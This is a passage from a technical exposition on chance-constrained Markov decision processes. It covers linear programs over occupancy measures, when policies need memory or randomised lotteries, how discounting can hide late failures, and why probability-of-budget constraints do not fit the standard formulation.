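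The values from this first program are unreliable for choosing actions. The objective involves only the starting state, so the solver may leave $J_t$ loose at states that have little effect on it, and an action that looks best under loose values may be poor. The second program therefore fixes $\lambda^*$ and puts some weight on every state, which forces all the values to be tight. Two further passes of dynamic programming then find the lowest-cost policy and the safest policy among the actions that are optimal for $\lambda^*$. Mixing these policies with the same formula for $w$ gives an exact optimum. If the lowest-cost policy already meets the limit, no mixing is necessary.

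For a finite model, the first of these programs is the dual of the flow program. Every linear program has a dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original, and $\lambda$ is the unknown for the reach-avoid limit. Many solvers report it alongside the flows, often as a "shadow price". In the two-leg example it is 2, which means that relaxing the limit from 0.55 to 0.56 would add 0.02 to the expected reward. For a small finite model, solving the flow program is enough to get both the policy and $\lambda$. The version in values is more useful when the state space is continuous or very large, because $J_t$ can be approximated by a weighted sum of a few chosen functions, leaving only the weights to solve for.

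Schmid and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle with random disturbances. They represented its position on an 11-by-11 grid, allowed 12 actions and ran each task for 15 steps. The cost was the commanded speed summed over the run. Each entry below gives the expected cost and the probability of success.

| Task | Required | Cheaper policy | Safer policy | Lottery of the two | Lottery on the continuous model |
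|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe set | 90% | 3.63, 90.00% | 3.63, 90.00% | 3.63, 90.00% | 3.95, 86.35% |
| Reach the target | 60% | 10.45, 51.72% | 13.57, 64.04% | 12.55, 60.00% | 12.11, 55.81% |
| Reach the target safely | 25% | 9.30, 24.68% | 9.93, 25.66% | 9.51, 25.00% | 9.39, 23.40% |

On the grid, the lottery meets each requirement exactly. It also has a much lower cost than the safest policy, which for the first task succeeds 94.70 percent of the time at a cost of 11.87, more than three times the lottery's. But on the continuous model that the grid approximates, all three policies miss their requirement by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. The linear program is exact only for the model used to build it, so a designer working from a grid should either refine the grid or set a higher probability in the program than the requirement states.

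The computation took 391 seconds on a desktop processor for each of the first two tasks and 579 seconds for the third. The ratio is close to 3 to 2, as one might expect if the time grows in proportion to the number of flag values.

### Several goals, and runs without a fixed length

A designer may want guarantees on more than one set at once, such as a probability of at least 0.5 for each of two destinations. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give a linear program for this, and theirs does not need a fixed last step. There are target sets $F_1, \dots, F_k$, all absorbing, with union $F$. The unknown $y(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ over the whole run. The constraints are

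$$\sum_a y(s',a) - \sum_{s \notin F} \sum_a p(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s,a) = \mu(s') \quad \text{for } s' \notin F,$$

$$\sum_{s \notin F} \sum_a p(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s,a) = y(s') \quad \text{for } s' \in F,$$

with all unknowns non-negative and the run starting outside $F$. The first line again says that flow out of a state minus flow in equals the probability of starting there. The second defines $y(s')$ as the total flow into a target state, and since a run can enter only once, this is the probability of ending there. The requirement for target set $i$ is then

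$$\sum_{s' \in F_i} y(s') \ge r_i.$$

The introductory example has one decision with three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.55 for target 1 and wants to maximize the probability of reaching target 2, the linear program chooses the first and third actions with equal probability. This policy reaches target 1 with probability 0.55 and target 2 with probability 0.25.

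When runs have no fixed length, a system that can loop forever may visit a state infinitely often, and the equations then have no finite solution. Etessami and colleagues first delete every state from which no target is reachable. They then show that the controller can always leave a loop without lowering the probability of reaching any target, and that dividing flows yields a memoryless policy that achieves the probabilities given by the linear program. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also counts visits before the goal, for models in which some policy reaches the goal with certainty.

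Solving for given thresholds takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Computing the exact trade-off curve between two targets can take much longer, because its number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

If a run can pass through one target and go on to another, the controller also has to remember which ones it has reached. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, build this memory into the state for two requirements, each of which can be satisfied by a finite part of the run (such as "visit A, then B"). Once the run has satisfied one requirement, the controller should maximise the probability of satisfying the other, and dynamic programming can compute this maximum in advance. The linear program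 is therefore smaller, because it covers only the part of the run before either requirement is satisfied.

In their test, a robot on a grid of 4 by 5 cells maximises the probability of visiting A and then B, subject to a minimum probability of visiting C. Some cells can push the robot sideways into barriers that it cannot leave. The highest achievable probability of visiting C is about 0.64, and a minimum below about 0.21 has no effect. Between these values, the policy randomises in a single cell, and raising the minimum changes only the action probabilities in that cell. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds to solve.

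Omidi and colleagues treat endless runs by counting long-run frequencies. If the goal and avoid sets are absorbing, a run that reaches the goal spends nearly all of its time there in the long run, so the average fraction of time in the goal set equals the probability of reaching it. Their program has an unknown $z(s,a)$ for the long-run fraction of time and a second unknown $y(s,a)$ for the flow that carries the system from its starting state to its long-run behaviour:

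$$\sum_a z(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, z(s,a),$$

$$\sum_a z(s',a) + \sum_a y(s',a) - \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s,a) = \mu(s').$$

The reach probability is the sum of $z$ over the goal set, and the safety constraint is that the sum of $z$ outside the avoid set must be at least the required probability of safety. No state has to be deleted, since $z$ stays finite even if the system idles forever. But the optimal plan can now include idling, because idling keeps the system out of the avoid set. When it does, dividing flows may not give a policy that achieves the optimum.

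## When the linear program's answer needs memory or a lottery

Solving the flow program and dividing flows works reliably when the run has a fixed length and the designer limits the probability of entering a single unsafe set. It is not enough when runs have no end, rewards are discounted, or there are requirements on several sets.

### Waiting forever

Omidi and colleagues use their three-state example to show what can go wrong when a run never ends. We can read it as a robot that stands at the edge of a busy road and can either wait or try to cross. Waiting leaves the robot where it is. Trying to cross leaves it there with probability 0.9, gets it across with probability 0.09 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. Once the robot has crossed or collided, its state never changes. The goal is to maximize the probability of getting across while keeping the probability of a collision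 at or below 0.09.

A stationary policy tries to cross with the same probability $q$ at every step. If $q$ is positive, however small, the robot eventually either crosses or collides, and the probability that it collides is 0.1. This is above the limit, so the only stationary policy within the limit has $q = 0$, and it never gets the robot across.

A lottery does far better. Before the start, the robot decides with probability 0.9 to keep trying until something happens, and otherwise to wait forever. Its risk is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and it gets across with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. With a step counter, the robot can get the same two probabilities by trying up to 21 times, trying a 22nd time with probability 0.86, and then waiting forever. A stationary policy can't remember the lottery's result or count tries, because the state is the same after every failed try.

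Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily close to 1. Let $\beta$ be the probability that a settled try is a collision, and set the limit at $\beta(1-\beta)$. The stationary optimum is still 0, while the lottery gets across with probability $(1-\beta)^2$. With $\beta = 0.005$, the lottery gets across about 99 percent of the time, but the stationary optimum is 0 because trying carries a risk of 0.5 percent, which exceeds the limit of 0.4975 percent by 0.0025 percentage points.

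The linear program for endless runs still has the right value, 0.81. In its solution, the long-run fraction of time in the waiting state is $z = 0.1$, and the flow through the action of trying, which is the expected number of tries, is $y = 9$. These numbers are hard to turn into a policy, because dividing the $z$ values gives a robot that always waits, while dividing the $y$ values gives one that always tries.

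The repair is to use both. Adapting a construction by Krass and Vrieze, Omidi and colleagues let the controller begin with the policy from $y$ and later switch, once and permanently, to the policy from $z$. At each step before the switch, if the system is in state $s$, the controller switches with probability

$$\frac{z(s)}{z(s) + y(s)},$$

where $z(s)$ and $y(s)$ are totals over the actions in $s$. (If one of the totals is zero, both policies use the other in that state.) At the road this probability is $0.1/9.1 = 1/91$. A robot that gives up with probability 1/91 before each try ends up waiting forever with probability 0.1, and so gets across with probability 0.81. The switching policy attains the program's value whenever the program has a solution, and it needs one bit of memory to record whether the switch has happened.

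A designer can spot the problem in the solver's output by looking for a state outside both the goal and the unsafe set where $z(s)$ and $y(s)$ are both positive. The plan sometimes settles in such a state and sometimes passes through it. If there is no such state, the stationary policy that uses the $z$ ratios where $z(s)$ is positive and the $y$ ratios elsewhere is optimal. This policy is also optimal if the solution is at a corner and the safety limit has some slack.

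In a larger test, a ship has to reach a port on a river with random winds. The ship fails if it hits the island or crosses the river's boundary, and it can anchor forever in one patch of shallow water. Omidi and colleagues solved the program for 12 safety levels and compared the switching policy with the stationary policy derived from the same solution. Half of the results are below.

| Required probability of safety | Switching policy reaches port | Stationary policy reaches port | Stationary policy stays safe |
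|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6500 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 |
| 0.6692 | 0.6690 | 0.6204 | 0.7122 |
| 0.7614 | 0.5553 | 0.5115 | 0.7898 |
| 0.8750 | 0.3402 | 0.3402 | 0.8750 |
| 0.9322 | 0.1600 | 0.1380 | 0.9375 |
| 0.9500 | 0.0829 | 0.0829 | 0.9500 |

The first two rows show the jump. Without an effective limit, the ship stays safe with probability 0.6691. When the required probability is 0.6692, the switching policy loses almost nothing, but the stationary policy becomes much more cautious than necessary and loses nearly five percentage points. The largest relative gain from switching is about 16 percent, at a safety level of 0.9322, but this is only two percentage points. These differences are far from the theorem's worst case. They may also overstate the loss from using a stationary policy, since another stationary policy could do better than the one compared here.

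In the same test, a ship that must avoid the unsafe set with probability at least 0.95 does so mostly by anchoring permanently. It anchors with probability 0.867 and reaches the port with probability 0.083.

This is consistent with the theorem of Etessami and colleagues that stationary randomised policies suffice for several absorbing target sets. Every requirement in that theorem is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target, so leaving a loop never makes the requirements harder to meet. A ceiling on collisions is an upper bound, and the robot at the road can remain safe without crossing only by staying in the loop.

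The ceiling is equivalent to a lower bound that requires the robot to avoid collision forever with probability at least 0.91. The theorem does not apply yet, because avoiding something forever is different from reaching a target. For requirements about endless behaviour, Etessami and colleagues add a new action wherever the controller could guarantee the desired behaviour from then on. The action leads to a new absorbing state, which represents stopping there and keeping the guarantee.

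At the road, the new action is "give up". The robot must now reach either the far side or the given-up state with probability at least 0.91, and the theorem applies. The optimal stationary policy in this enlarged model gives up with probability 1/91 at each step and otherwise tries. The original model has no given-up state, so the controller needs one bit of memory to record that it has given up. The switching policy uses the same bit and the same probability of 1/91.

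### Discounting hides late failures

Discounting would make the trouble with waiting disappear. The textbook proof that stationary policies suffice shows that a stationary policy can match the occupancy measure of any other policy. As Xuan and Wang point out, this typically requires either a discount factor or a model in which every run ends in a single target set. It is tempting, then, to discount everything. But with a discount factor $\gamma$, the flow from unflagged states into the unsafe set $U$ no longer adds up to the probability of entering. It adds up to

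$$E\big[\gamma^{\tau_U}\big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, P(\tau_U = t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an entry at step 100 counts as 0.37 and an entry at step 500 as less than 0.01.

For the robot at the road, the discounted program with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a stationary solution: try with probability 10/11 at every step. Its discounted values are 0.09 for collision and 0.81 for crossing, the same as those of the correct solution. The true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so the robot exceeds the collision limit. The error is small because most tries are settled early. If all entries into the unsafe state came at step 100, a discounted limit of 0.05 would allow a true probability of almost 0.14.

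The discounted figure is correct for a system that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, because $\gamma^t$ is then the probability that it is still running at step $t$. For other systems, the error shows up in long simulations, where failures occur more often than the limit allows and many of them come late in the run.

Discounting can also make a starting state look safer than it is. Omidi and colleagues computed the states from which a controller can guarantee that a simulated pendulum stays within bounds forever. They compared these with an approximation by Akametalu and colleagues that discounts the future. With a discount factor of about 0.99 per step, the approximate safe region extended slightly beyond the true one, and with 0.97 it extended further. From the extra states, every policy has some chance of leaving the bounds.

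The safety limit doesn't need discounting, even on an endless run, because the probabilities of first entering an unsafe state at each step never add up to more than 1. A designer may still have good reasons to discount the reward, which gives the problem a discounted objective and an undiscounted limit. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) show how to reconcile the two in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*.

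They add three variables to the state. One is a bit for "safe so far", which is the flag $b_t$ with its values reversed. Another bit is 1 only at the step of the first violation, so it equals $b_{t+1} - b_t$ at step $t+1$. The third variable stores the discount factor itself:

$$\phi_0 = 1, \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \gamma\, \phi_t.$$

In terms of rewards, and for a run that starts outside $U$, the problem becomes to

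$$\text{maximise } E\Big[\sum_t \phi_t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t (b_{t+1} - b_t)\Big] \le \delta.$$

Both are now plain sums over steps, with the discounting inside the reward. The limit is exact because the differences $b_{t+1} - b_t$ add up to 1 if the run ever enters $U$ and to 0 otherwise. Cordiano and colleagues prove that strong duality holds if some policy stays strictly below the limit, so the penalty method still finds the optimal value.

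The stored discount factor matters because the best policy changes over time. Suppose the penalty for entering $U$ is $\lambda$. At step $t$, future rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma^t$ but the penalty is not, so relative to those rewards the penalty is effectively $\lambda/\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value used in the simulated vehicle test, this is 13 times as large after 50 steps as at the start. An optimal controller therefore becomes more cautious as the run goes on, which a stationary policy in the original model cannot do.

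The stored factor takes infinitely many values on an endless run, so the linear program would be infinite. Cordiano and colleagues work with continuous states and train neural networks to approximate the value function. For a small finite model, the designer can more simply keep separate flows for the first $N$ steps and assume that a system still unflagged after those steps follows the safest policy from then on. Omidi and colleagues show that one stationary policy is safest from every state at once, so the remaining risk from each state is a fixed number, and the program can count it toward the risk limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.0007 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and $N = 200$.

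Cordiano and colleagues also conclude that a deterministic policy is enough. Their argument relies on continuous dynamics, and on the risk values of successive policies approaching a limit as the penalty converges. A finite model may meet neither condition. In requirement A, for example, the risk jumps at the optimal penalty, and the best policy has to randomise.

### Several sets at once

When a requirement involves more than one set, the controller may have to remember which of them the run has already visited. In an example from Xuan and Wang, a robot should maximize its probability of reaching a goal while visiting a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. It starts in one of two places with equal probability. From the first, it can go to the goal and stay there, or it can attempt to visit a checkpoint, which succeeds with probability 0.1 and returns it to the first place whether or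 not it succeeds. From the second, it must choose between the goal and a checkpoint, and it cannot return from either.

At the first place, the best policy is to keep attempting the checkpoint until an attempt succeeds, and then go to the goal. This requires memory because the place looks the same before and after a successful attempt. At the second place, the best policy is to choose the goal with probability 0.2. Under this policy, the robot visits a checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6.

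The main disadvantage of having no memory in this example is that the robot takes longer. A robot with a stationary policy could leave the first place for the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. It would visit the checkpoint before leaving in 99 percent of cases, and with a suitable choice in the second place it would reach the goal with overall probability 0.595. But it would make about a thousand attempts on average, while the robot with memory needs ten.

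For two requirements of this kind, Xuan and Wang prove that the controller needs at most three stationary policies: one until the run satisfies either requirement, and one for each requirement that may then remain. If the requirements are logical tasks, a small automaton tracks progress on each, and the model's state includes the states of both automata. In their grid test, the automaton for "A, then B" has three states and the one for "visit C" has two, so the 20 cells become 120 states. Both requirements are about reaching something, so waiting forever never helps and the controller needs no bit to record that it has given up. Their result doesn't cover a ceiling on the probability of entering an unsafe set.

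Suppose a designer sets a separate limit on the probability of entering each of $k$ unsafe sets, and the run continues after an entry. Entering the same set again does not add to that probability, so the best policy may depend on which sets the run has already entered. Tracking this takes one flag per set, and $k$ flags have up to $2^k$ combinations. With ten sets, a model of 1,000 states can grow to about a million. A designer who cares only about the probability of entering at least one of the sets can merge them into one and use a single flag.

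This growth is probably unavoidable in general when the controller has to reach many sets. Randour and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy can reach each of several sets with given probabilities is PSPACE-hard, even if all the probabilities are 1. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems take more than polynomial time.

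The proof turns a logical formula into an MDP. The run goes through the variables one by one. The controller sets some of them to true or false, and a fair coin sets the others. Each clause becomes a target set, made up of the values that would make the clause true. The controller can visit every target set with certainty exactly when it can make the formula true however the coins land, and deciding whether it can do so is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

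A second construction shows how much the controller may have to remember. A coin toss sends the run left or right at each of $k$ junctions, and the controller then chooses the direction at $k$ more. For each pair of junctions, the run must visit both a left state and a right state, so the controller must choose the opposite direction to the coin. It therefore has to remember all $k$ tosses, which means distinguishing $2^k$ possible histories, for a requirement with $2k$ target sets.

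These results matter less when there are few sets, because solving the general problem takes time exponential in the number of sets but polynomial in the size of the model. Two or three sets are usually manageable. The hardness proof also does not apply directly to unsafe sets. If the permitted probability of reaching each one is zero, the problem is easy because the controller only has to avoid their union.

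Having many sets causes no explosion if they are nested, each inside the next. Entering one set then means having entered all the larger ones, so the controller only has to remember the smallest set entered so far. Randour and colleagues use this to solve the nested problem in polynomial time. They make $k+1$ copies of the model and, whenever the run enters a smaller set, move it to the copy for that set. In every copy they add an action that stops the run in a new absorbing state, much as Etessami and colleagues do. Reaching a given set then amounts to stopping in the copy for that set or a smaller one, so the polynomial-size program for absorbing targets applies.

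Unsafe sets that represent degrees of severity allow the same saving in memory. Suppose an operator sets separate limits on the probability that a machine ever exceeds 80, 90 and 100 °C. The policy only has to track the highest threshold crossed so far, which has four possible values, whereas three independent flags would have eight combinations. With ten thresholds, it would have to track 11 values instead of 1,024.

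## Why a budget constraint does not fit the standard linear program

Requirement B, $P(\text{damage} > 1) \le 0.10$, constrains total damage. The standard linear program cannot express it because the occupancy measure does not determine the probability of two units of damage, as a short calculation with the two-leg example shows.

### Three robots with the same occupancy measure

The two robots described earlier have the same occupancy measure. One, the independent robot, tosses a coin before each leg, and the other, the matching robot, tosses once for both legs. A third, the alternating robot, tosses once to decide which leg to drive fast and drives the other slowly.

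The alternating robot also goes fast on each leg with probability 1/2, so all three have the same occupancy measure, with an expected reward of 1 and expected damage of 0.5. Two units of damage are possible only if both legs are fast, and two fast legs both cause damage with probability 1/4.

| Robot | P(fast on both legs) | P(damage > 1) | P(any damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
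| Matching | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The matching robot breaks requirement B and the other two meet it. The requirement depends on a value that differs for each of the three robots, but all three have the same occupancy measure, so no function of that measure can express the requirement. Choosing a different cost $c(s,a)$ or using a solver that accepts nonlinear constraints would not help.

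The occupancy measure still determines a range for the probability of two units of damage. Let $v$ be the probability that the robot is damaged on leg one and then goes fast on leg two, so that $P(\text{damage} > 1) = v/2$. These robots are damaged on leg one with probability 1/4, so $v$ can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the probability of two units anything from 0 to 0.125. The alternating and matching robots are at the two ends of this range, and the limit of 0.10 is between them.

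This does not conflict with the textbook result that a stationary policy can match another policy's occupancy measure, because the two policies can still produce different distributions over trajectories. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the result for every policy with a finite occupancy measure and stress that the trajectory distributions can differ.

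In their example there is one state and two actions, "repeat" and "stop". One policy repeats exactly $n$ times and then stops. Without discounting, the matching stationary policy repeats with probability $n/(n+1)$ at every step, which also gives $n$ repeats on average. Now let each repeat use one unit of battery, and set the budget at $n$. The counting policy never exceeds it. The stationary policy exceeds it with probability

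$$\Big(\frac{n}{n+1}\Big)^{n+1},$$

which is 0.35 for $n = 10$ and approaches 0.37 as $n$ grows. Here one could tell the policies apart by recording the time step in the occupancy measure. In the two-leg example that does not help, because the three robots agree at every step.

Laroche and colleagues also show that any trajectory the original policy can produce has positive probability under its stationary match. Replacing a policy with its match can therefore introduce budget violations where there were none, but it can never eliminate them all. The independent robot is the match for both the matching robot and the alternating robot. It exceeds the budget half as often as the matching robot, whereas the alternating robot never exceeds it.

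### Averaging policies and drawing lots between them

One might hope to avoid the problem by considering only memoryless policies. A memoryless policy in the two-leg example consists of the two probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, and these determine everything, including

$$P(\text{damage} > 1) = \frac{f_1 f_2}{4}.$$

Requirement B then becomes $f_1 f_2 \le 0.4$. The pairs $(1, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 1)$ both satisfy it, each with a probability of exactly 0.10, but their midpoint $(0.7, 0.7)$ has a probability of 0.1225 and violates it. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the set of memoryless policies that meet requirement B is not convex, and no system of linear constraints on $f_1$ and $f_2$ can describe it.

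This can prevent a gradient method from finding the best memoryless policies, which are $(1, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 1)$, each with a reward of 1.4. If the method starts with $f_1 = f_2$ and uses exact gradients, the two values stay equal, so it can do no better than 0.632 on each leg, for a reward of 1.26.

Choosing one of the two policies at random gives a different result from averaging their action probabilities. If a fair coin decides before the start whether the robot follows $(1, 0.4)$ or $(0.4, 1)$, the probability of two units of damage is 0.10, as it is under each policy alone, so the random choice meets requirement B. It has the same occupancy measure as the averaged policy $(0.7, 0.7)$, but the robot goes fast on both legs with probability 0.4 instead of 0.49.

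Nonconvexity in the action probabilities is not enough to show that a budget constraint does not fit the standard linear program, because limits on ordinary expected costs can have it too. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut with probability $f_1$ and, once there, speeds with probability $f_2$, and speeding on the shortcut costs one unit. The expected cost is $f_1 f_2$, and limiting it to 0.4 produces the same nonconvex set. The standard linear program avoids this by using the occupancy measure $d$ as its unknowns instead of the action probabilities. The expected cost is then $d(\text{shortcut}, \text{speed})$, and the limit on it is linear.

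Requirement B still gives a nonconvex set when the unknowns are occupancy measures. Every run of the two-leg example visits Leg 2, so the occupancy measure is linear in $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the occupancy measure of $(0.7, 0.7)$ is the midpoint of the other two policies' occupancy measures.

### Reach constraints have the same problem

It is tempting to conclude that budget constraints are nonconvex and reach constraints are linear. But the probability of any damage also differs among the three robots, which is why requirement A needed a flag. In this example the two probabilities are closely linked. Damage can only be 0, 1 or 2, so

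$$E[\text{damage}] = P(\text{any damage}) + P(\text{damage} > 1).$$

For a given occupancy measure, the left side is fixed, so when one probability rises, the other falls by the same amount. If the occupancy measure determined either probability, it would determine both.

Over memoryless policies, whether a reach constraint gives a convex set can depend on the direction of the inequality. Requirement A, an upper limit of 0.55 on the probability of any damage, gives a convex set of pairs $(f_1, f_2)$, but a lower limit of 0.5 does not. Someone might want a lower limit if the robot were instead a drone searching for a lost animal in two fields, each of which it can cross low or high. A low pass detects a trace of the animal with probability 1/2, and a high pass detects nothing. The owner wants at least one detection with probability 0.5 or more. Flying low over either field and high over the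 other achieves this. Averaging these two plans means flying low over each field with probability 1/2, which lowers the probability of at least one detection to 0.4375.

The flag made requirement A linear by turning "damaged" into a set of states that the system never leaves. Omidi and colleagues use the same principle in a proof. They show that if two policies give the same state probabilities at every step, they also give the same probabilities for when the system enters such a set. If costs are non-negative, adding a budget counter to the state makes "over budget" such a set too, so the same argument applies.

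### Both constraints are linear over trajectories

Write $P_\pi(\omega)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the complete trajectory $\omega$. For a run of fixed length in a finite model,

$$P_\pi(\text{cost} > B) = \sum_{\omega:\ \text{cost}(\omega) > B} P_\pi(\omega).$$

This is a sum of some of the numbers $P_\pi(\omega)$, so it is linear in them. The probability of entering $U$ is also such a sum, taken over the trajectories that enter $U$. If a lottery follows $\pi_1$ with probability $w$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, the probability of each trajectory is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two policies. The probability of any event is then the same weighted average. Two policies that meet a budget chance constraint therefore always have lotteries that meet it. (Not every measure of risk behaves this way. The conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over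 the worst given fraction of outcomes, can be higher for a lottery than for either of its policies.)

A lottery does not take us outside the set of history-dependent randomised policies. Let $h$ be the history so far, including the current state, and let $P_i(h)$ be the probability that a run under $\pi_i$ begins with $h$. The policy

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{w\,P_1(h)\,\pi_1(a \mid h) + (1-w)\,P_2(h)\,\pi_2(a \mid h)}{w\,P_1(h) + (1-w)\,P_2(h)}$$

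produces every trajectory with the same probability as the lottery. It uses the history to work out how likely it is that the lottery would have drawn each policy, and weights their actions accordingly. For the lottery between $(1, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 1)$, this gives a robot that goes fast on leg one with probability 0.7. On leg two, it goes fast with probability 0.57 if leg one was fast and with certainty if leg one was slow. It goes fast on both legs with probability 0.4, as required.

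We can even write a linear program for requirement B without deciding what the controller should remember. Let $y(h,a)$ be the probability that the run begins with history $h$ and the controller then takes action $a$. The flow constraints are

$$\sum_a y(s_0,a) = \mu(s_0), \qquad \sum_{a'} y\big((h,a,s'),a'\big) = p(s' \mid s,a)\, y(h,a),$$

where $s$ is the last state of $h$, and the budget limit is

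$$\sum_{\substack{(h,a)\ \text{complete}\\ \text{cost}(h,a) > B}} y(h,a) \le \delta, \qquad y(h,a) \ge 0.$$

The objective is also linear, since it is the sum of each complete trajectory's reward times its probability. The problem is size, because with 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there can be about $3 \times 10^{29}$ complete trajectories.

The standard linear program is small because it merges all histories that end in the same state at the same step. Merging is harmless when the histories also agree on every past event that still affects the reward or the constraint. At leg two, requirements A and B both divide the histories into the same two groups, damaged and undamaged, so for such a short journey the budget constraint needs no more memory than the reach constraint.

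On a longer journey of ten legs, a limit on the probability of any damage still requires only two groups of runs, while a limit on the probability of more than five units of damage requires seven: one for each total from zero to five, and one for runs already over budget.

The objective can also force the controller to track accumulated cost, even when the constraint is about reaching a set. Schmid and colleagues (2026) study a problem in which a vehicle must satisfy a reach-avoid constraint but only the cost of successful runs counts. The optimiser can also leave a run out of both the cost and the success probability, and does so when the run is too expensive. This decision depends on the run's accumulated cost, so the model has to include it. In their test, this turned a 50 by 50 grid of positions into a 50 by 50 by 225 grid.

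### When a penalty finds the optimum

Convexity also matters for the penalty method, in which each penalty $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The lowest of these bounds equals the optimum if strong duality holds, which depends on the class of policies the controller may use.

Allowing lotteries over the class does not change the bound. A lottery's penalised reward is an average over the policies it may draw, so it cannot exceed the best policy's penalised reward. In a finite model with runs of fixed length, the lowest bound equals the reward of the best lottery within the limit. The gap between this bound and the optimum without lotteries is therefore the extra reward that lotteries would bring. The table gives the bound and the optimum for the two requirements.

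| Policies allowed | A: best reward | A: lowest bound | B: best reward | B: lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | 1 | 1.47 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Memoryless, randomised | 1.32 | 1.47 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| History-dependent, deterministic | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| History-dependent, randomised | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The last row has no gap for either requirement. This holds for every finite model with runs of fixed length, as long as some policy meets the limit, because the program over histories is linear and a linear program has the same optimum as its dual. The policy that earns 1.7 under requirement B always goes fast on leg one. On leg two it always goes fast if undamaged, and goes fast with probability 0.4 if damaged.

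The row for memoryless randomised policies is more surprising, because the reach constraint has a gap of 0.15 despite its convex feasible set, while the budget constraint has no gap despite its nonconvex one. For requirement A, the lowest bound is at $\lambda = 8/3$, where always going fast and always going slow are equally good and every other memoryless policy is worse. A lottery between these two policies that goes fast on both legs with probability 0.73 earns 1.47 within the limit, which no single memoryless policy can do.

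To see what makes the difference, consider the best reward as a function of the limit $\delta$. For memoryless policies it is

$$4\big(1 - \sqrt{1-\delta}\big) \ \text{ for the limit on any damage}, \qquad 1 + 4\delta \ \text{ for the limit on damage} > 1,$$

until the limit is loose enough to allow going fast on both legs. The first curve bends upwards, so a lottery between a strict and a loose limit earns more than the best policy for the limit in between. The second is a straight line, on which a lottery gains nothing.

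In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for constraints on staying in a safe set. They optimise over probability distributions on policies, which makes the constraint linear. If the best reward from a single deterministic policy is a strictly convex function of the permitted risk over some interval, a lottery over policies does strictly better throughout that interval. Their proof concerns deterministic policies with adjustable parameters, but the convexity argument applies equally to the randomised policies here.

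The same curve appears in the theory of expected-cost constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) calls it the perturbation function and proves strong duality when the function is concave and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). For expected costs, the function is concave because randomised policies can achieve any average of two occupancy measures. For a budget chance constraint, a policy that averages two occupancy measures may have a different violation probability from the lottery, so the proof does not apply to memoryless policies in the original model, but it does apply once the controller has enough memory.

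One can sometimes close a gap by rewriting the constraint. Taking logarithms turns requirement A, for memoryless policies, into

$$-\log\Big(1 - \frac{f_1}{2}\Big) - \log\Big(1 - \frac{f_2}{2}\Big) \le -\log 0.45.$$

The left side of the constraint is a convex function, and the best penalty on it gives the correct memoryless optimum of 1.32. But the penalty is no longer an average over runs, so working backwards from the last step does not, in general, find the best policy in a larger model.

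For both requirements, deterministic policies can fall short of randomized ones, even with full memory. Randour and colleagues give a simpler example, with no randomness in the model. The controller chooses once between two runs, each of which satisfies a different one of two conditions, and each condition must hold with probability at least 1/2. Choosing by a fair coin flip meets both thresholds, but every deterministic policy misses one. The penalty method does not detect this shortfall because its bound is the value of the randomized policy.

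Randomness in the environment can sometimes make a randomized policy unnecessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that deterministic policies have no gap for expected-cost constraints under a non-atomicity condition, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. Intuitively, a controller that observes a noisy position to many decimal places can use the last few digits in place of a coin flip.

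Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, obtain a similar result for a robot that moves in continuous time under random disturbances and must stay within a safe region with high probability. They write the probability of failure as the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the robot leaves the region before the deadline and 0 otherwise. Since their cost stops accumulating when the robot leaves, the controller does not need a flag. Under an assumption about the dynamics and the cost, they prove strong duality without approximating the constraint.

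### What published claims of nonconvexity refer to

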